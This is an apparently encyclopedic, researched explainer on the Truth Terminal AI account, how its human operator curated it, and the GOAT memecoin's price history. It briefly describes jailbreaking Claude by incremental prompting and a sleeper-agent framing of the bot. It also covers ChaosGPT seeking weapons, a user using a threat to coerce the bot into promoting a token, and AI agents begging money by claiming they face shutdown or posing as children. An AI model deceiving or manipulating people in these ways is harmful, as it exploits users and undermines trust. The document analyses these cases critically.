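# Autonomous AI Social Media Accounts: Truth Terminal and Its Successors

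## What an AI-run account is, and why Truth Terminal drew attention

Truth Terminal is an account on X (formerly Twitter) that Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, started in 2024. An AI model writes its posts, which are mostly crude jokes, memes and musings about existence. In October 2024, an anonymous user created a cryptocurrency with a name taken from one of those posts. The account endorsed the token, and within weeks the token's total market value exceeded a billion dollars. A wallet under Truth Terminal's name held some of the tokens, so people began to call the account the first AI millionaire.

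The main dates are these:

- 19 March 2024: Ayrey launches Infinite Backrooms, a project in which two copies of Claude 3 Opus, a model made by the company Anthropic, converse with each other.
- 17 June 2024: Truth Terminal starts posting on X.
- 8–9 July 2024: the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen notices the account and grants it $50,000 in bitcoin.
- 10 October 2024: somebody launches the token Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), and Truth Terminal endorses it.
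- November 2024: GOAT peaks at $1.3 billion. By 19 December it is down to $510 million.
- January 2025: Ayrey sets up a foundation through which the AI is supposed to enter into contracts, with human custodians to help.

The dates up to October come from *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a timeline by the cryptocurrency news outlet Blockworks. The peak and the fall come from *Ew*, McGrath's (2024) news report for Fortune, and the description of the foundation comes from *Slop World*, Blake Dodge's long article for the news site Pirate Wires. The sources disagree on some details. Dodge says the X account opened in July, while The Information, a technology news site, puts its release in the spring. Blockworks' June date is the most specific of the three.

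### Why people noticed

Truth Terminal had a few dozen followers before Andreessen began to chat with it, according to The Information. Dodge also places Andreessen among the first few dozen, and reports 8,000 followers by the end of the account's first week online. Blockworks counted 113,000 in October, and by March 2025 there were about 250,000. Because a famous investor took an interest before most followers arrived, it is hard to say how far the posts would have spread on their own.

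In October, a story about software earning its own fortune went viral. The newsletter amistrongeryet, whose writer was sceptical and new to crypto culture, retold it roughly as follows: a performance artist sets up a bot, Andreessen becomes obsessed with it and sends bitcoin to help it escape, and the bot keeps posting about its invented gospel until a cryptocurrency appears. *Truth Terminal*, a discussion that the investors Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) posted through their firm a16z, introduced the account as an "autonomous chatbot" that produces its content independently.

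Autonomy was also a selling point. Blockworks wrote that GOAT's blockchain already held millions of joke tokens, nearly all of them half-baked, and that buyers could justify picking this one because AI agents had spent months making it. Anyone who held GOAT so had a financial reason to believe the story and repeat it. But the same article called the label "AI agent memecoin" only half true, because Ayrey approved the posts before they were published. The article also speculated that Ayrey had nudged the bot towards Andreessen.

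*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), an academic paper that discusses the case, quotes Ayrey's remark that it was a study in "the tail risks of unsupervised infinite idea generation". "Unsupervised" fairly describes Infinite Backrooms, where two models kept talking with no person in the conversation, but it is misleading for the X account, whose posts needed a person's approval.

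### From a model to an account

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and calculates how likely each possible next word is. Software picks a word according to those odds, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the text is complete. Because the pick is partly random, the same opening can produce different text each time. An operator (the person or company that sets up an AI-run account and can change or stop it) can therefore generate twenty drafts of a post and publish only the funniest.

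A model that has only been trained on a huge body of text continues whatever text it receives. Dodge gives the example of a student who asks such a "base model" for help with homework and gets the reply "I have to get it done tonight", which is a plausible next line but no help. Companies turn base models into assistants by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a chosen set of texts to change how they write or behave. Outsiders can also fine-tune a model if its files are public. Ayrey built Truth Terminal by fine-tuning an open model, Llama 70B, with about 500 megabytes of training data, according to *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation.

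A model only produces text, so it cannot post until somebody connects it to software that takes actions on its behalf over many steps. The combination is called an agent. *AgentMark* (2026), a paper on how to trace the behaviour of such systems, prints the instructions for a simulated Twitter user. The model receives a name, a profile and some posts, and must return a probability for each of six permitted actions: write a post, like one, repost, quote, follow somebody, or do nothing. In the sample answer, liking a post gets 0.3, writing one gets 0.25, following gets 0.2 and doing nothing gets 0.25. The software can then pick one action at random using those probabilities and carry it out. Whoever wrote the software decided which six actions exist, which posts the model sees and how often the cycle runs.

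An agent framework supplies the memory, tools and schedule in reusable form, so a new operator may need to add little beyond a description of a personality. *Deterministic AI Agent Personality Expression through Standard Psychological Diagnostics* (2025) includes such a description for an agent that trades cryptocurrency. The agent should have a dry sense of humour, refer to obscure memes and avoid clichés. It may post whenever it decides a thought is worth sharing, but must first check a log of its earlier posts to avoid repeating itself or posting again too soon. The instructions also include a sentence, written by a person, telling the agent that it is "highly autonomous in making trading decisions".

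### Tokens, prices and keys

A memecoin is a cryptocurrency token that gives its holder no claim on any earnings or assets. Its price depends on attention, which *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* traces to hype among small investors and to the internet lore behind the meme. Pump.fun, the platform on which GOAT began, lets anonymous users create a memecoin and put it on sale within minutes. Such platforms were unfamiliar enough in October 2024 that Fortune, in *Solana soars 19% thanks to an AI memecoin frenzy* (2024), mistook pump.fun for a person and attributed GOAT to "an anonymous developer known as Pump.fun".

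*Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) explains how pump.fun sets prices. A formula called the bonding curve raises the price with every purchase, and the increases get steeper as more people buy, so later buyers get fewer tokens for the same money. Early holders gain when others buy after them, which makes a mention from a popular account very valuable to them.

Market capitalization is the latest price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. In the summer of 2026 CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*, a page on a price-tracking site, showed GOAT at about 1.4 cents with almost exactly a billion tokens in circulation, for a market capitalization of $14.1 million. The highest price on record was $1.35, which gives $1.35 billion for the same number of tokens. Buyers did not have to put in that much money, because when one buyer pays a higher price for a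 few tokens, all the others become worth more on paper. Each large sale, however, pushes the price down. Liquidity is how much of a token a holder can sell without greatly lowering its price, and *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* lists low liquidity among the typical features of memecoins.

A wallet is an address that holds cryptocurrency on a blockchain, a shared public ledger of transactions. Anyone with a copy of the wallet's private key, a secret number that authorises payments, can spend what it holds, and the ledger records a valid payment the same way whether a person or a program signed it. Payments into a wallet need no key and generally no consent, so an AI's wallet can come to hold a million dollars' worth of cryptocurrency without the AI having done anything with money. Dodge describes how fans and scammers made memecoins in Truth Terminal's honour and sent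 them to its wallet, hoping the visibility would drive up the price.

### Six questions about autonomy

People who call an account autonomous may mean any of several things, and the evidence for each is different. It helps to ask separately:

1. **Who chose the training data?** Fine-tuning on forum jokes yields a different character from fine-tuning on legal opinions, and somebody picked the texts.
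2. **Who wrote the text?** A model, a person, or a person who edits what a model drafts.
3. **Who selected it?** If there were many drafts, somebody or something decided which one the public would see.
4. **Who pressed publish?** Either a person approves each post or a script sends it out unseen.
5. **Who controls the login?** Whoever does can change the password, delete posts or silence the account. The platform can close it over everybody's head.
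6. **Who holds the private key?** Money in the wallet is at the disposal of that person or program and nobody else.

The first three, together with the choice of what the model sees while it runs, make up curation, meaning human choice over what goes into a model and what comes out in public. The answers can vary independently. A company can write a week of advertisements without AI and have a script publish them automatically. A model can also write every word of an account while its operator discards nineteen of every twenty drafts. Such selection matters a great deal in explaining why an account became popular, because its followers are responding to the operator's taste as well as the model's output.

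Truth Terminal only partly fits the description of an AI-run account. A model writes the text, but Ayrey helps choose what is used. In his interview with CIP, he asked "what is the agent here?" and explained that he selects "branches" of the output and follows the novel ones. According to Blockworks, he also approved the posts. The Daily Dot looked at the wallet that received Andreessen's bitcoin and could not establish how the agent was interacting with it, "if at all". According to *Truth Terminal*, an entry in the cryptocurrency encyclopedia IQ.wiki, Ayrey may control the wallets and all the activity in them. Horowitz and Andreessen's description of a chatbot generating its content independently is therefore right about the writing but misleading about the selection and publishing.

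The amount of human control over such an account can change over time. An operator who approves every post in July may let a script take over in December. Operators also keep control even when they do not use it, since one who has not touched an account for months but knows the password can shut it down in a minute.

Outsiders can check very little of this. A blockchain shows that a payment left a wallet, but not who decided to make it. A finished post reveals almost nothing about discarded drafts. For most of the six questions, the public has to rely on what the operator says. Without that information, readers can go badly wrong, as they did with an earlier Twitter account.

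### Three earlier accounts

Horse_ebooks began in 2010 as a spambot, a program that posted scraps of text and links to sell e-books. Its nonsense was often funny, and it gained a devoted following. In September 2011 Jacob Bakkila, who worked at the media company BuzzFeed, took it over from its owner and began writing the posts himself. "The idea was to perform as a machine," he said later, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Horse_ebooks Is Human* (2013). On 14 September 2011 the label that Twitter attached to each post changed from "via Horse_ebooks" to "via web", according to the journal article *The Moral Act of Attributing Agency to Nonhumans*. Many fans noticed the change and some suspected that a person had stepped in, but most happily went on treating the account as a bot.

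Two years later the New Yorker named Bakkila and his collaborator Thomas Bender. Hyperallergic's *Trompe l'Tweet* (2013) quotes a programmer who compared the news to learning that Deep Blue, the chess computer, "has a guy inside". Popular Science's *Was Twitter Account Horse_ebooks A Prank, Or Art?* reports that people felt betrayed. Hundreds of thousands of followers had read the posts closely and with affection, but the prose had not revealed that a person was writing them, and a technical label was better evidence of that than anything in the text.

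Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and it based its replies on its exchanges with users. Some users set out to make it offensive and succeeded so quickly that Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours, blaming a coordinated effort by trolls. Software wrote and published Tay's posts without a person's approval, so the bot would score well on the second and fourth questions above, but strangers still had a large influence on what it wrote. Whoever replies most to an account that reads its replies can steer it, and the people who promoted their tokens to Truth Terminal in 2024 understood this.

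In April 2023, an anonymous user created ChaosGPT by telling Auto-GPT, an early agent framework that ran OpenAI's model GPT-4 in a loop, to destroy humanity. The agent made plans, searched the web for the most powerful weapons and posted on its own Twitter account. It caused some alarm and a lot of amusement. ChaosGPT arguably had more freedom to choose its next step than Truth Terminal, because a man approved Truth Terminal's posts, but it had no money and no crowd of people who stood to gain by helping it.

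Appeals for money from AI agents have since become common. In September 2026, Tangermann (2026) reported in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that a flood of agents were begging for $20 and warning that they would be shut down if nobody paid. Some pretended to be children. For someone who gets such a message, it is more useful to know who can spend the $20 than whether the agent or its operator thought of the plea.

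## How Truth Terminal was made and who chose its posts

Truth Terminal grew out of conversations that Ayrey had with Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, through Anthropic's interface for developers. He was jailbreaking the model, which means getting it to depart from the behavior its maker trained into it. He wanted odd ideas rather than the drug recipes some people seek this way. According to Pirate Wires, he got them by raising subjects on which Claude wrote freely, such as consciousness or vanishing into the void, and pushing a little further with each message. Because the hobby was taking up his evenings, he decided to automate it by having two copies of Claude talk to each other.

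### Two Claudes and a joke religion

The result was Infinite Backrooms, in which a script keeps passing messages between two copies of Claude, presenting each message as if a user had typed it. According to Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, the set-up encouraged the copies to draw pictures with typed characters and explore the "nature of cognition".

Ayrey gave one of the two copies a prompt (the text a model starts from) full of talk about self-awareness. He gave the other a prompt, popular among enthusiasts at the time, that made it imitate a computer. The logs therefore read like a session at an old command line, in which one copy types commands and the other prints the computer's supposed output.

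*Truth Terminal: A reconstruction of events*, a late 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, gives more of Ayrey's instructions to the copies. He told them to explore their dreams and let their imagination run free. He assured them they were in a safe environment and gave them Ctrl+C, the keyboard shortcut that stops a program, as a "safeword". He also promised to step in if the conversation became dangerous, but he never stepped in.

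The post is almost certainly wrong that Ayrey fine-tuned Claude on text from places like 4chan, an anonymous message board known for crude humour. A commenter objected that he had only prompted Claude, partly with the help of other copies of Claude. Claude's files are not public, and Pirate Wires also describes prompting. The mistake matters for the question of who did what, because fine-tuning changes a model, while a prompt only gives it text to continue. The logs therefore show what ordinary Claude 3 Opus writes after a peculiar opening.

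The same post attributes some of the weirdness to a high temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The software raises every word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one word has a 90% chance and the only alternative has 10%, a temperature of 2 changes the chances to 75% and 25%. Unlikely words then appear more often, and the text soon stops making sense. But Anthropic's interface accepted temperatures only up to 1, and a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the strangeness must have come from the prompts and the model itself.

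There is some independent evidence about how much the model contributed. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that in about a third of some 9,000 conversations, the two copies converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. Sometimes they acted out the death of the ego or finished each other's sentences. Anthropic researchers later saw pairs of newer Claude models drift towards spiritual subjects without Ayrey's prompts. In *Claude Finds God*, an Asterisk interview about those results, the Anthropic researcher Kyle Fish suggested that the models might have many leanings and that this one might be slightly stronger than the rest, but he stressed that the causes were uncertain. Even a slight leaning could produce this drift when two models talk only to each other, because each reply builds on the last. If a leaning grew by 10% with every message, it would be about 17 times as strong after thirty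 messages.

The obscene part of the religion comes from goatse, a shock picture from the early web that shows a man stretching his anus open. In one Backrooms conversation, the two copies invented a faith in which contemplating the picture brings spiritual insight, and wrote mock scripture for it. Ettinger's October 2024 report for the Daily Dot, *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become...*, calls the creed the "Goatse of Gnosis" and quotes several of its verses. Pirate Wires traces the creed to that single conversation, whereas Blockworks reports that the models returned to goatse and "booty folklore" over several months.

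It is also unclear how the word "goatse" got into the logs. At some point Ayrey asked Claude to make goatse memes with Minions, the yellow cartoon characters, and Claude refused. Pirate Wires mentions the memes but doesn't date them. If he asked before the religion appeared, and if any of those chats fed into a Backrooms prompt, the theme started with him. If the copies of Claude brought up goatse without such a cue, it came from Claude's original training.

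Ayrey's next steps are better established. He thought the religion was "quite a sticky meme", and on 20 April 2024 he published a paper about it, *When AIs Play God(se)*, with Claude as co-author. Its stated affiliation was the "Department of Divine Shitposting" of an invented university. The paper used the term "LLMtheism" for religions that large language models make up, with the goatse faith as its case study. According to the LessWrong post, the copy of Claude that helped with the writing had taken no part in the Backrooms conversations, so Ayrey had to bring the theme to it. In a passage that Ettinger quotes, he argued that such ideas might "break human cognitive and cultural constraints". Within about a month of the site's launch, Ayrey had picked one theme from a large collection of logs and written about it at length, which gave goatse a much bigger role in what followed than its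 share of the logs would have.

### Training a clone

Ayrey then fine-tuned a version of Llama, Meta's family of open models. Fine-tuning goes through the chosen texts word by word and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make each next word in the text slightly more probable. A passage that appears ten times in the data gets ten rounds of adjustment, so the mix of texts matters as much as their content.

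The sources disagree about what Truth Terminal was trained on. The LessWrong post says that Ayrey used the paper and about 500 of the most bizarre Backrooms conversations. Blockworks reports that he also used material from the darker parts of the internet. Pirate Wires, whose writer interviewed Ayrey, reports instead that Ayrey trained the model on his own chats with Claude because he wanted an AI clone of himself that could talk to Claude forever. Ayrey's interview with CIP fits this version better, because he said that about 500 megabytes had been enough for the model to grasp his "ontology", his picture of how the world is put together.

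The 500 conversations are unlikely to make up all 500 megabytes of the training data. A megabyte holds about a million characters, or roughly 170,000 English words, so each conversation would have to be the length of a long novel. Either the training data included much more than those conversations or somebody mixed up the numbers.

Ayrey says the clone went wrong because a mistake in his code made the program oversample the moments when he had said something Claude refused to go along with, so that these made up most of the training data. He had hoped the model would have his curiosity and self-reflection, but Pirate Wires describes the result as a nihilistic, attention-seeking teenage version of him, "bizarrely horny" and fond of the goatse gospels. His explanation is plausible, since a model trained mainly on a man provoking a reluctant chatbot would be expected to provoke people too.

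If this is how it happened, the voice that followers took for an alien intelligence was largely Ayrey's own, exaggerated by accident. A log that Ettinger quotes supports this idea. In it, Truth Terminal lists goals that involve fart jokes, forests and an "existential hope lab", and Ayrey describes himself as a "trafficker of existential hope", according to Blockworks. The model could have picked up "existential hope" from his chats or from something he typed later, but it is unlikely to have come up with the phrase independently.

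The story of the coding error is uncertain, because only Ayrey can vouch for it and the article that tells it is unreliable about dates. The article says he woke up with the idea for the clone one July morning, but the account was already posting on 17 June, according to both the Truth Terminal entry in Know Your Meme (2024) and the LessWrong post. The LessWrong post names the model as Llama 3.1, which Meta didn't release until 23 July, so Ayrey must have started with an earlier Llama. He may have switched afterwards.

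### One post, from prompt to publication

The LessWrong post reproduces part of the text that the model received for one of its early tweets. The text imitates a computer terminal. It gives an example of the command for posting to Twitter, with fields for a message and a picture, and explains how to list other commands. This is followed by a warning in capitals that the model sometimes gets stuck on one thread of thought and must always return to Twitter. The text then calls the posting command the model's best friend.

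The model continued this text as any language model does, producing a posting command with a message inside the quotation marks. The message described a dream in which the writer was a machine learning model trapped in a loop, trying to learn the board game Go but repeating the same moves and thoughts. The writer was relieved to wake up and "very grateful to be human".

The subject of this post came from the prompt. A few lines earlier, the prompt included a warning about getting stuck on one thread of thought, and the model wrote a dream about doing exactly that. Somebody had presumably added the warning after watching the model repeat itself. The turn at the end is the model's own, and it is rather good. Without the prompt, the post looks like a machine brooding on its condition, which helps explain why people found such posts uncanny.

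Ayrey chose which of the model's outputs the public saw. He told CIP that he selected "branches", which is a common way of working with such models. The operator has the model generate several continuations of the same text, picks the most promising, and generates several more from there. Ayrey did not tell CIP how many continuations he looked at, but three at each of five steps would give 243 possible routes, of which the public would see one. He said that he steered towards novelty, which is the quality Truth Terminal's admirers praised.

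Finally, software recognised the command and sent the message to X. Accounts of the process differ most on whether the software did this immediately or waited for Ayrey's approval.

### The first goatse posts

According to the LessWrong post, which links to the tweets it discusses, the account spent its first two and a half weeks posting general musings and light-hearted memes. On the morning of 5 July it announced that its main source of new information would be /x/, 4chan's paranormal board, instead of X. By that night it was posting about goats and excrement. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, a user asked it a question containing the phrase "deep shitposts". It replied about three hours later, mentioning goatse for the first time. From then on it presented promoting the "Goatse Singularity" as its purpose. Blockworks dates the start of this to 7 July, probably because of a time zone difference.

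A model trained on texts about goatse will bring up goatse sooner or later. Once it has, its earlier posts and the replies to them can become part of the text it continues, which makes the next mention more likely. This is enough to explain why Truth Terminal kept mentioning goatse. The LessWrong post instead treats the behaviour as an example of a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until something in its input triggers a hidden behaviour. Researchers have built such models on purpose by training them to respond to a particular cue.

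Alternatively, the model may have been writing about goatse since June while Ayrey chose other branches, and the published posts would look the same. The announcement about 4chan is no better evidence, because a model can write that it has changed its source of information when nothing has changed. Software that Ayrey had set up determined what the model could read, and the LessWrong post could not confirm that the model had any access to 4chan.

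### The Andreessen grant

On 8 July Ayrey posted a picture of what Truth Terminal had told him it would do with $5 million. The LessWrong post credits this picture with catching Marc Andreessen's attention. The timing fits, since Andreessen posted "FREE Truth Terminal" 71 minutes later, according to the posting times encoded in X's post ID numbers. The public record suggests that Ayrey simply chose one of the model's answers and posted it under his own name, and that it appealed to Andreessen. Ayrey may have nudged the bot towards Andreessen, as Blockworks had guessed.

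The account and Andreessen then negotiated in public. Truth Terminal replied that it would "also buy marc andreessen", as Blockworks reports, and posted that the two were discussing whether he would buy it and set it free. Andreessen asked whether it would accept a grant instead. The account asked for its own CPU, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" in case its ability to make money suffered, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. According to Ettinger, it also suggested a stipend for its creator, who had been looking after it for a while.

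The two priced items total $30,000 to $45,000, so $50,000 would cover both and leave at least $5,000 for the CPU and the stipend. Andreessen called the terms "acceptable", asked for a bitcoin address and sent 0.86643115 bitcoin, saying he looked forward to updates. Ayrey confirmed that the money had arrived. On the published evidence, Andreessen asked for no share of future income, no say over the account and nothing else in return. Truth Terminal wrote that it was willing to make money only in ways that fitted its "core goals", which it listed as fart jokes, poetry and thinking about the goatse singularity.

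The requests also included a plan for a token that only users who had interacted with the account enough could buy. The reasoning was that only people with a real interest in the project would then be able to sabotage it later. This is a peculiar business strategy, and it reads like the work of a language model. The plan predated the grant, contrary to the account Horowitz and Andreessen gave in October, which said the grant "sparked" Truth Terminal's ambition to launch a token.

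The plan's origin is less certain. In the log with the list of goals, Truth Terminal wrote that it wanted a token launch to raise $5 million, the same sum as in the picture Ayrey had posted. The log almost certainly dates from July, because in it Truth Terminal wrote that it had 8,500 followers and had just received the grant, although Ettinger presented it in October as the latest conversation on the site. The model was probably repeating a figure from its earlier exchange with Ayrey.

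This negotiation was unusual mostly because Andreessen paid. Many chatbots in 2024 could have produced a wish list with prices, but few people would have given them money. According to the LessWrong post, the bitcoin went to Ayrey's wallet. Ettinger noted that whoever controlled the wallet soon moved most of the money through a series of other wallets.

### Approval, deletion and filtering

In October 2024, once the account was famous, Ayrey had to explain how he ran it. According to Ettinger, Ayrey said he had the login for the X account but did not post to it, and that he had deleted only two posts, both containing the goatse picture. He had also said in a public question-and-answer session that he was watching the account in real time to reinforce its learning.

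This seems to conflict with Blockworks' statement, in the same month, that Ayrey approved the posts before they were published. If he approved every post, he must have approved the two pictures and then changed his mind. If the software posted without waiting for him, the deletions are easier to explain, but the reported approval is harder to explain. According to the LessWrong post, the model had been able to post autonomously since June, which supports the second explanation. The statements could be reconciled if Ayrey steered the conversation that produced the posts, so that almost everything that reached X came from a branch he had chosen, but rarely stopped a command once the model had written it. He could then truthfully say both that he selected branches and that he did not post. This is a guess, and he may also have changed the procedure between June and October.

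Ayrey's part in the endorsement of GOAT is easier to check because it happened in public. The LessWrong post links to a tweet in which he asked Truth Terminal whether it endorsed the token and would buy some, and it endorsed the token twelve minutes later. The Information, however, reported that the bot promoted the token without any prompting from Ayrey. Other users had been tweeting at the account about the token, so it might well have said something without him. The endorsement was worth a great deal of money to anyone who already held GOAT.

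Strangers also influenced the posts. After October, people incessantly promoted their tokens to the account. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that it once tweeted about a token because a user had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. A model writing as a character will often play along with a threat to that character, and the user exploited this to get the token advertised. Ayrey either did not see the post in time or let it through. He later built a filter that reduced the account's exchanges about cryptocurrency. After that, he controlled some of the model's input as well as what the account published.

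By March 2025 he was reviewing at least some posts before publication, though the arrangement may have been different in the summer of 2024. He told Pirate Wires that he hoped to bring in a specialist in childhood trauma, partly because of "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet".

### The six questions answered

| Question | Answer for Truth Terminal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the training data? | Ayrey, though a coding error may have changed the mix | Stated only by the operator, and accounts of the contents conflict |
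| Who wrote the text? | The fine-tuned Llama model | Documented for posts that appear in Ayrey's published logs; otherwise stated only by the operator |
| Who selected it? | Ayrey, from an unknown number of drafts | Stated only by the operator |
| Who pressed publish? | Ayrey or his software; by 2025 he was withholding some posts | Unknown for 2024; stated only by the operator for 2025 |
| Who controls the login? | Ayrey | Stated only by the operator |
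| Who holds the private key? | Probably Ayrey | Unknown |

Even the one entry marked as documented depends on Ayrey, because he published the logs. Ettinger reports that in mid-October 2024 Ayrey said he was going to add a connection that would let Truth Terminal check its wallet balance and act on it. This suggests that Truth Terminal, though described as a millionaire, could not yet check its own balance.

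### Performance or discovery

One reading is that Truth Terminal was performance art by a human, with a language model as the main prop. Ettinger quotes a user on X who wrote that the AI had not planned anything and "was coached into saying dumb shit". Ayrey's role gives this reading a lot of support. He picked the goatse conversation out of the logs, wrote the paper, assembled the training data, and chose among the model's continuations. He also published the picture that brought in Andreessen and asked the question that led to the endorsement. If he had skipped any of these steps, the story would probably have ended there.

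Truth Terminal differs from Horse_ebooks in important ways, however. Jacob Bakkila wrote the Horse_ebooks posts himself, while there is no sign that Ayrey wrote Truth Terminal's. Bakkila also hid his role for two years, whereas Ayrey acknowledged his within about a month. According to Know Your Meme, he revealed himself as the account's creator in mid-July, and according to the LessWrong post, his role was apparent from early on. If the coding error happened as he describes it, he also did not design the character, but was trying to make something gentler and kept the result because it was funny.

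The opposite reading spread more widely. An X account called AISafetyMemes said that two AIs had created a meme and that another AI had "discovered it, got obsessed, spread it like a memetic supervirus". The first part is reasonably accurate. Two copies of Claude did write the goatse scripture, and results from Anthropic's researchers suggest that at least its mystical tone owed little to Ayrey. But "discovered" is wrong, because Truth Terminal's obsession came from its training data, not from finding the goatse gospel while browsing. LessWrong and Blockworks reported that Ayrey had trained it on the paper, while Ayrey himself said he had trained it on chats in which he asked Claude for goatse memes.

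Ayrey has defended a version of this second view. In the CIP interview he said that the model had persuaded him to take actions on its behalf through "the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". He was probably sincere, and in one sense he was right, because he would not have put in the work for a dull model. But people also do things on behalf of novels and football clubs. His interest is evidence of the output's quality, but he still decided what to do with it. Later in the same interview he warned against treating such systems as people with souls, and said that Truth Terminal "speaks like a teenage boy, but it reasons like a toddler", which suggests that it needed a lot of human help.

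On balance, the performance view explains more of what happened. The model wrote the sentences, some of which were funny in a way few people could have matched at that pace, and Claude produced much of the religion. But Ayrey mostly decided which theme to pursue, what to train on and which branch to follow. Someone could measure the model's and Ayrey's contributions by running the same model with the same prompts, publishing the first draft every time, and comparing the public's response with its response to a curated account. This can't be done for 2024, because the audience, the novelty and Andreessen's interest cannot be reproduced.

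The largest gap in the record is how many branches Ayrey discarded. His interviews are consistent with throwing away one draft in ten, which would be light editing, or ninety-nine in a hundred, which would make the account largely a product of his selection. Outsiders also cannot rule out that he wrote an occasional post himself, or that an unpublished prompt told the model to court investors, though there is no particular reason to think he did either. The main evidence is Ayrey's own description of his role, and he had an interest in how people saw it because the account's fame rested on the belief that the AI acted for itself. It counts in his favour that he volunteered the remark about branches, which weakens that belief. A full set of timestamped drafts, matched against the published posts, would settle most of these points.

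### How the account is run now

Pirate Wires published the most detailed later description in March 2025, when Ayrey was holding back some posts and filtering out talk of cryptocurrency. His research lab, Upward Spiral, had also given Truth Terminal a forum where it talked with invited people, including some who study AI consciousness, child development and dreams. The lab wanted it to absorb "pro-social" values through training. Ayrey said it had become sweeter in these conversations and kept offering to give him all its memecoin money.

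Nobody appears to have published a comparable account of how Truth Terminal operates in 2026, so it is unknown whether Ayrey still reviews the posts and whether the model he trained in 2024 still writes them.

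## What blockchain records show about the GOAT token and Truth Terminal's wallet

Most of what outsiders know about Truth Terminal's posts comes from Ayrey. GOAT transactions are easier to check because the token is on Solana, a public blockchain. Anyone can look up when a wallet created the token, which wallets received it and what people paid for it on Solana. Most people use a block explorer, a website that turns the ledger into readable pages. It shows each wallet as a string of letters and digits, without the owner's name.

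### From a post to a billion dollars

On 10 October 2024 Truth Terminal posted that "Goatseus Maximus" would fulfil the prophecies of the "ancient memeers", and that it would keep writing about Goatseus Maximus until it existed. A few hours later, a wallet whose address starts with EZX7c created a token of that name on pump.fun, according to data from the block explorer Solscan reported by the news site Unchained. The launch cost less than $2, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024).

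The owner of the wallet that launched GOAT is anonymous. According to ForkLog, the same wallet launched another token called Gospodin, named after a fictional pet of Truth Terminal's. The owner was therefore probably reading the account closely and trying out more than one name from it. Ayrey wrote on 13 October that somebody else had made GOAT and tagged the bot. The ledger can't confirm this, since anyone can open a wallet without giving a name, but nothing in the published record contradicts him.

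Several X users replied to the bot's post with the token's contract address, the string that identifies a token on the blockchain. Later that day, Truth Terminal wrote that it was happy to see the meme take off. On 11 October it endorsed GOAT by name, after Ayrey publicly asked whether it did. The model needed no new training to use the replies, as long as they appeared in the text it was continuing, although CoinDesk reported that the bot had absorbed the users' posts into its training data.

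The price had started to climb by then. CoinMarketCap's price-tracking page, *Goatseus Maximus price*, lists a low of $0.0000195 on the day of the launch and a high of $1.36 on 17 November. At the lowest price, $20 would have bought about a million tokens, worth $1.4 million at the peak. Figures for late 2026 come from Byerly's (2026) *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Hits Self Reported Market Capitalization of $15.72 Million* and Solana Compass' *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Coin Price*, a page that tracks trading on the blockchain.

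| Date | Market capitalization of GOAT | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024, at the lowest price | about $19,500 | CoinMarketCap |
| 11 October 2024, before the endorsement | $1.8 million | CoinDesk |
| 16 October 2024 | $300 million | CoinDesk |
| 24 October 2024 | $722 million | Fortune |
| 17 November 2024, at the highest price | about $1.36 billion | CoinMarketCap |
| 19 December 2024 | $510 million | McGrath |
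| 9 September 2026 | $15.7 million | Byerly |
| 24 November 2026 | $10.2 million | Solana Compass |

By late November 2026 GOAT cost about one cent, more than 99% below its peak and lower than any price CoinGecko had on record that summer. Much of the remaining activity is betting on the price through perpetual futures, contracts that pay out according to a token's price without requiring anyone to own it. CoinGecko's summer figures show 28 times as much trading in these futures as in GOAT itself.

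### How pump.fun and trading pools set a price

On pump.fun, a program sells tokens from a stock and buys them back, so someone who wants a token minutes after its launch doesn't have to wait for another owner to sell. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* gives the formula for the bonding curve described earlier, which sets the price. The program tracks two reserves, an amount of money X and a number of tokens Y, and every trade must leave their product, k, unchanged. For a very small purchase, the price per token is X divided by Y.

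A larger purchase costs more per token because the price rises during the purchase. Buying q tokens raises the money reserve from k/Y to k/(Y − q), and the buyer pays the difference, kq/(Y(Y − q)). On a new curve, the starting money can be just a number in the formula, so the creator doesn't have to put up real money.

Suppose a curve starts with a nominal $5,000 and a billion tokens. The first 100 million tokens cost $556 and the next 100 million cost $694. Once buyers have taken half the tokens, another 100 million cost $2,500. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* applies this to people who copy a successful trader's purchases, and shows that the copier always faces a worse reserve than the trader did. In this example, a trader buys 100 million tokens for $556 and a copier immediately buys the same number for $694. If the trader then sells first, the trader gets $694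 and the copier gets $556. The trader's profit of about $139 equals the copier's loss.

A token that sells well on pump.fun moves on to ordinary exchanges. Solana Compass lists GOAT's largest trading pool on Raydium, an exchange that runs as a program on Solana. The pool holds GOAT and USDC, a token designed to be worth one dollar. Sellers put GOAT in and take USDC out. A standard pool follows the same rule as the curve, keeping the product of the two reserves constant, but both of its reserves are real.

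A hypothetical pool holds 10 million tokens and $5 million, so the price is $0.50 per token. If a billion tokens exist, the market capitalization is $500 million, a hundred times the money in the pool. Without fees, each trade leaves the product of the two reserves unchanged at 50 trillion. If a holder sells a million tokens, the token reserve rises to 11 million and the money reserve falls to 50 trillion divided by 11 million, or about $4,545,000. The seller receives the difference of about $455,000.

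| Tokens sold at once | Value at the starting price | Money received | Price afterwards | Market capitalization afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $500,000 | about $455,000 | $0.413 | $413 million |
| 10 million | $5 million | $2.5 million | $0.125 | $125 million |
| 990 million (everything outside the pool) | $495 million | $4.95 million | $0.00005 | $50,000 |

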